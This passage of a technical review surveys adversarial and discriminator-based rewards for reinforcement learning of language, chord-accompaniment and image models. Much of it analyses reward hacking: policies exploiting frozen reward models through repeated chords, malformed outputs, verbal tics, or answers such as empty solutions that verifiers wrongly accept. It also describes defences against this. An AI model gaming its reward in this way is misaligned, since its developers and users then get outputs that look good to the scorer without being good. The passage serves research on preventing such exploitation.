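For a task without a verifier, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the expert answer. GPT-5 also judged the results, and chose the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem over the original 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model's. No people rated the poems, so the improvement may partly reflect GPT-5's preferences as a judge.

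Training on poetry was less stable than on mathematics. The rewards of both roles went up and down, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to GAN discriminators that overfit to passing quirks of the generator, citing Karras and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because the results in that study got steadily worse instead of oscillating. The poetry curves look more like the cycling that the replay buffer was supposed to prevent.

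The reward settings may have contributed to the swings. On poetry, the critic earned only 0.5 for declaring a tie, no more than it could expect from guessing, so it had little incentive to declare one when it was uncertain. Cai and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they suggest the swings may also reflect real ambiguity between equally good styles of poem.

### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

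*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trained a critic on the experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. Its method, R-AIRL, can give a reward for every token, for one token in 15, or only for the last. It uses the logit of the critic's probability as the reward, as AIRL does for robots, and averages the rewards over the answer, so longer answers gain no advantage.

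Three measures were meant to stabilize training:

- A replay buffer held the 50 most recent batches.
- The critic received three updates for every policy update, so that it could keep up.
- Clipping kept every reward within a fixed range.

Clipping turned out to be unimportant. Fanconi and colleagues tried five clipping ranges on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy varied between 52% and 58%. Accuracy was 58% with no clipping. They kept the buffer and the extra critic updates in all these runs, so the test does not show the effect of either.

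The choice of which reasoning to label positive or negative mattered much more. When all the expert's reasoning was labelled positive and all the policy's negative, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose to 56% when the policy's reasoning was labelled positive if its final answer matched the expert's. This change stops the critic from penalizing good reasoning because the policy wrote it, the flaw that Żołna and colleagues found with robot arms. But a verified reward also works by checking a final answer against a known correct one. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no verifier, yet much of its success seems to depend on this check.

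More detailed rewards were less reliable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K with a reward based on the last token, but 38.4% with rewards for every token, well below the 70.1% from fine-tuning. In some runs, the learned reward rose and the critic's accuracy fell towards 50% without any lasting improvement in the policy's answers. Critic accuracy near 50% was an equally unreliable sign of success in the Klask experiment.

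### Larger judges

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of RARO, whose largest model had 7 billion parameters. The closest follow-up, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), used a separate judge with up to 32 billion parameters. The judge outputs, without reasoning first, the probability that a single answer came from the reference set, and this probability is the policy's reward.

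This judge matched verified rewards on multiplying four-digit numbers, although RARO's ablations suggest that it should fail because it uses neither pairs nor reasoning. On a programming version of Countdown, a policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook one trained with verified rewards after 4,000 steps. The adversarial runs were longer than those with verified rewards, so the Countdown result does not show that the judge's signal was better.

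Judging single answers may have worked here because of how the judge used by Bou and colleagues scores them. If it rates an answer as 50% likely to be the expert's, the answer gets 0.5 every time. RARO's single-answer critic samples a verdict, so the same answer gets 0 or 1 at random. The guessing problem may therefore come more from sampling verdicts than from judging answers one at a time.

Bou and colleagues also managed without a replay buffer on these tasks, and added one only in their last experiment, on writing grant abstracts. They skipped the judge's updates whenever its recent accuracy was too high, much like the pauses in the Klask experiment, whereas Fanconi and colleagues gave the judge extra updates. Bou and colleagues used newer models, from the Qwen3 family, so RARO's smaller shared model may still have needed its buffer.

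A judge's ability may limit what this kind of training can teach. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using only the reward from a discriminator that started as a copy of the same model. The policy learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were not correct any more often.

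## A discriminator added to a task reward

Training on a discriminator's reward alone can improve style without improving correctness, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiment. But a policy can also raise a task reward with outputs that no person would produce. Three systems from 2025 keep a task or preference reward and use further examples to limit how much the policy can exploit it. The examples come from human composers in the first system, another image generator in the second, and a rule that checks mathematical answers in the third.

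### A KL penalty towards data

Suppose a policy earns a task reward $R$ plus $\lambda$ times the logit of an ideal discriminator, which separates reference data from the policy's current outputs. That logit is the logarithm of the density ratio, and its average over the policy's outputs is minus the KL divergence from the data. The policy therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto p_{\text{data}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

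This is the usual KL-penalized objective with the reference data in place of the starting model. An ordinary KL penalty needs the reference model's probability for each output. Nobody can compute that probability from a collection of songs, so the discriminator uses samples to estimate the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the data.

The change helps if the reference data contain fewer exploits than the starting model produces. In the earlier three-answer example, a coefficient of 0.25 raised the overrated answer C from 1% of outputs to 57.7%. If C appears only once in 10,000 reference examples, it reaches only 1.3% at the same coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.1, C would reach 85% even with these data, so clean data do not help much if the task reward has too much weight.

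### Repeated chords in live accompaniment

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, similar to a language model, to accompany a melody with chords. It has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note that sounds at the same moment. The network first learned to predict the chords in pop and folk songs. Finished songs rarely contain mistakes, so the network learned little about recovering from a wrong guess. Wu and colleagues therefore continued training it with reinforcement learning.

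The reward for harmony came from frozen networks that had learned which melodies and chords belong together. The policy raised this reward by repeating a few simple chords. One musician who later played with a system like this complained that it gave "the same two chords". A rule already penalized playing one chord more than four times in a row, but a policy can avoid that penalty by alternating chords.

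A KL penalty did not prevent the repetition, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so the result does not show that a stronger penalty would also fail.

Generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that learns to tell the chord sequences in real songs from the policy's current ones. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{harmony}}(x, y) + R_{\text{rules}}(x, y) - \log(1 - D(y))$$

where $x$ is the melody and $y$ the chords. The last term is the reward from GAIL. It rises with the density ratio, as the logit does, but it cannot fall below zero. A sequence that the discriminator firmly rejects earns 0, so a policy can afford rejection if this gains it more elsewhere.

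That may explain what happened when Wu and colleagues removed the rules. The policy produced malformed sequences of a kind no song contains, and the discriminator did not stop it. Restoring only the rule against malformed sequences made the output valid again.

### A threshold for updating the discriminator

A discriminator that learns too fast leaves the policy without a useful signal, so Wu and colleagues limited its updates. Training had 1,000 policy updates in two phases:

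1. During the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator received one update for every five of the policy's.
2. After that, it was updated only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the latest three policy updates, exceeded 1.0.

If every output earned a reward of exactly 1.0, the discriminator's value for each would be $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. If the policy matched the songs perfectly, that value would be 0.5 and the reward 0.69, so the discriminator's updates would stop at the equilibrium. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and 27 in the second, so it was frozen for about 97% of the second phase. However, a policy that exploited it would raise the adversarial reward and trigger the next update.

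The right amount of discriminator training varies between tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) examined a method that uses a discriminator to measure how far a policy has moved from a reference policy. In a traffic simulation, the discriminator loss of the method's original version stayed at about 1.4. If that loss is the sum of the usual two terms, a discriminator that always returned 0.5 would have a loss of $2 \log 2$, or about 1.39. But in simulations of glucose control and a pandemic, training the discriminator for too long slowed convergence and barely reduced its loss.

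### Simulations and a study with 12 musicians

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord, and variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different patterns in a set. The table covers test songs, songs from a collection left out of training, and sessions with a second model that improvised the melody. ReaLchords is an earlier accompaniment system trained by reinforcement learning.

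| System | Harmony, test songs | Variety, test songs | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection | Harmony, second model | Variety, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 36.2% | 16.4 | 65.0% | 18.1 |
| ReaLchords | 48.4% | 21.0 | 47.5% | 8.4 | 62.6% | 7.5 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | 44.7% | 8.0 | 54.0% | 5.7 |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 47.0% | 11.3 | 64.8% | 12.9 |
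| Chords in the original songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | 78.4% | 11.0 | – | – |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, variety on the test songs averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The two-point gain in harmony was about as large as the variation between runs. When Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, the discriminator raised variety from 16.9 to 26.6. They measured variety with the Vendi score, using features from one of the harmony reward networks, so it was not a fully independent measure.

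Twelve experienced musicians then played with ReaLchords, GAPT and the model with only ordinary training. They rated how well each system's harmony matched their melody, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions, but its lead was statistically significant only over ReaLchords, and only for adaptation speed and control.

The musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator. ReaLchords also trained on only one of the three song collections and had no entropy bonus, so the musicians' ratings support GAPT as a whole. The evidence for the discriminator itself comes from the simulations.

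### Retraining a preference model on reference images

GAPT puts a discriminator beside a frozen reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the reward model itself into the discriminator. Its method, Adv-GRPO, trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. An earlier method, Flow-GRPO, used PickScore as a frozen reward and raised the score, but human evaluators rated its images lower in quality than SD3's.

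Adv-GRPO takes its reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image, with eight for each prompt. PickScore gave many of these good images low scores. Whenever the policy's images outscore the reference images on average, Adv-GRPO retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network with the standard GAN loss, using the reference images as positives and the policy's images as negatives.

The trigger treats policy images that outscore the references as a sign of reward hacking. This makes sense only while the references are actually better. A policy that surpassed Qwen-Image would also set off retraining, and PickScore would learn to mark down its improvements. The trigger can also miss an exploit that raises the scores of poor images to just below those of the references. Mao and colleagues report that the policy's images outscored the references throughout training, so the program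 was apparently retraining PickScore almost continuously.

The policy still scored well on PickScore with retraining. SD3 started at 21.70, Flow-GRPO raised this to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO reached 22.78. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.84, a gain about an eighth as large as without the penalty.

### Matching the win rates to their comparisons

Experts compared pairs of images on aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality, meaning freedom from distortions and other defects. The abstract and detailed results of Mao and colleagues' paper give a 70.0% win rate over Flow-GRPO for quality, but the introduction gives the same figure for aesthetics. The abstract also lists a 72.4% win rate alongside it, which comes from a different reward and baseline.

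| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy and image similarity | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy and image similarity | SD3 | Match with prompt | 77.6% |
| Discriminator built on DINO | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
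| Discriminator built on DINO | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

Retraining PickScore reduced the damage without removing it. Adv-GRPO's images still lost to SD3's on quality, even though evaluators found them more attractive.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many experts judged each pair. Its main text implies that all 12 did, but its appendix describes three per pair. Either way, each comparison covered 100 prompts, so a 70% win rate is unlikely to be chance.

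### Rewards that cannot be retrained

One of Mao and colleagues' rewards measures whether the text in an image matches the text in the prompt. They call such rule-based rewards unsuitable for adversarial training because the rewards are deterministic and have no gradient. GRPO can train the policy without that gradient, since it uses only the reward's numerical value. But a fixed rule can't be trained against the policy, because it has no weights to adjust when the policy exploits it.

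Mao and colleagues therefore combined the rule with a second reward for similarity to a reference image:

$$\lambda\, R_{\text{rule}}(x_g, c) + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g, x_r)$$

Here $x_g$ is the generated image, $c$ the prompt and $x_r$ the reference image. The similarity comes from CLIP, the image and text network that *AdvFD* used as an independent check. Both parts stay frozen, so the 85.3% win rate is evidence for using reference images but not for co-training. GAPT instead leaves the rules unchanged and trains a separate discriminator alongside them.

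The version built on DINO, a network that extracts visual features, has no task reward. Its only reward is the output of a small classifier on top of the frozen network, which learns to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier gets ten updates for each generator update, the reverse of GAPT's ratio. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 without being directly rewarded, and reached 0.91 when the rule was part of the reward.

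Mao and colleagues also swapped the reference images for anime or science fiction pictures, and the generator adopted those styles. The discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the references from the generator's images, whether that is better quality or only a different look.

### Correct answers as positives

When a mathematical problem has a known answer, the policy can supply its own positive examples. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the known one. On a set of graded solutions, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But the set contained 549 correct solutions, so the program found only 63% of them. It often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites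 another study in which more than 38% of the answers that rules marked wrong were correct.

Cooper's reward model, VerifyRM, copes better with varied formats. It has 1.5 billion parameters and receives the question, the known answer and the policy's solution. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question, and VerifyRM's scores for them determine the policy's GRPO update.
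2. Math-Verify checks the solutions, and the program picks one of the accepted ones at random as the positive.
3. An assistant language model rewrites the positive into a plausible but wrong solution, trying again until Math-Verify rejects the result. This is the negative.
4. VerifyRM trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the positive above the negative.

If the program cannot form a valid pair, it skips the question in part 4.

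Because these labels describe whether a solution is correct, not who wrote it, VerifyRM avoids the problem in adversarial imitation where the discriminator had to reject even the agent's good behavior. But the negatives are rewritten solutions, so they never include the policy's actual exploits. If the policy found that VerifyRM accepted an empty answer, no training pair would directly correct the error.

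Rejection by Math-Verify is also weaker evidence than acceptance, since 28% of the solutions it rejected in the graded set were correct. This rate should be lower for solutions that the assistant deliberately changed to make them wrong, but the assistant was the same small model that the policy started from, and it may sometimes have changed only the format.

### Frozen and updated reward models in Cooper

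Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems with each kind of reward. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Math-Verify as reward | VerifyRM, frozen | VerifyRM, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

These averages come from the paper's five individual scores. For Qwen, the paper reports averages of 38.9% with the frozen model and 54.9% before training, but neither matches those scores.

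With the frozen model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and accuracy collapsed, whereas with updates the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is strong evidence that the updates prevented reward hacking over the length of these runs. But the updates also gave VerifyRM extra information from Math-Verify, so the test does not show how much of the benefit depended on their timing. Hong and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training VerifyRM on the same number of extra pairs in advance and then freezing it.

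Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by half a point, which could be chance, and it cannot run without Math-Verify. Its main result is that a rule like Math-Verify can keep a reward model from being exploited, not that combining the two works much better than using the rule alone.

VerifyRM's accuracy on the graded solutions did not predict the collapse. It was 89.4% before training and stayed at about 89.7% throughout the updates. The frozen version was almost as accurate as the updated one, but only the updated one resisted exploitation. Similarly, AI judges that agreed well with people still accepted empty answers.

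### What the positives leave out

The three systems obtain positives in different ways, and each source limits what the scorer can learn.

| | GAPT | Adv-GRPO with PickScore | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of positives | Existing songs | Another image generator | The policy's own answers, checked by a rule |
| What the scorer cannot determine | Whether the chords fit the melody | Whether a difference from the references is a defect | Whether an answer that the rule wrongly accepts is an exploit |
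| Good but unusual outputs | Low reward if rare in the songs | May lose reward when PickScore is retrained | Never serve as positives if the rule cannot read them |

GAPT's discriminator receives only the chords, not the melody. When Wu and colleagues gave it the melody as well, variety on the test songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 49.7% to 46.7%. They suggest that the extra input made it easier to memorize particular songs. Leaving out the melody was safe because the harmony reward already accounted for the melody.

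Sounding like real songs can still conflict with accompanying a melody well. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the adversarial reward, harmony fell to 45.6%. A chord that suits the melody but rarely appears in pop or folk music would get a low adversarial reward, although none of their tests measured this directly.

Under the formula for the combined optimum, a high task reward can make a rare kind of output common, so the policy can do better than the average reference example. But the optimal policy gives no probability to any output absent from the data, however good it is. This limit is less strict in practice, because a real discriminator generalizes from a finite sample and GAPT's reward has a floor of zero.

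Cooper sets no such limit, because a correct solution can be a positive even if it looks nothing like earlier ones. Its weakness is that 4% of the solutions it accepts are wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports mixed findings on how much such errors matter. In one study, training with a verifier error rate of up to 20% lowered validation reward by less than a point, while other studies found that reinforcement learning amplified a small amount of hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that, when a fixed verifier only labels answers right or wrong, the information available during training may not distinguish correct answers from exploits. Cooper's rule is fixed in the same way. If a policy found an answer that both Math-Verify and VerifyRM wrongly accepted, that answer could become a positive and raise VerifyRM's score for similar answers.

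Many open-ended tasks have neither a rule for scoring outputs nor a collection of good examples. For these tasks, developers can ask a language model to label the policy's newest outputs, as in OAIF, a method Wang and colleagues describe. However, the language model's mistakes then become part of the reward.

### Later alternatives to a discriminator

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of any of the three systems. Later work has tried other ways to limit exploitation of a preference reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image, video and audio generators, describes DDRL, which penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the same direction of KL divergence that SeqKD minimizes. DDRL needs reference data but no discriminator. Another method, GARDO, mainly penalizes outputs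 whose scores are uncertain, and this penalty needs no reference data.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) replaced positive examples with written descriptions of what to avoid. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model against a frozen reward model, once for counseling and once for creative writing. Every five steps, a larger language model read 32 of the policy's responses and could propose one new penalty for a behavior the reward model seemed to reward. An AI judge then checked every response against the penalties, and each penalty that applied lowered the response's score by half a point.

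Scores on outside benchmarks show how far quality fell after its peak. The benchmarks use different scales.

| Training | Counseling, peak | Counseling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised peak quality and slowed its decline, but quality still slipped by the end. Without them, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Either habit would be harmless in a single response, but a frozen reward model does not penalize it for becoming more common.

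Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had discovered. That did not prevent reward hacking, and adding the penalties still improved the results. This suggests that retraining on known exploits has limits, though the experiment did not test updating the reward model throughout training, as Cooper does. The program also drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it, so the penalized behavior can return until the larger model detects it again.
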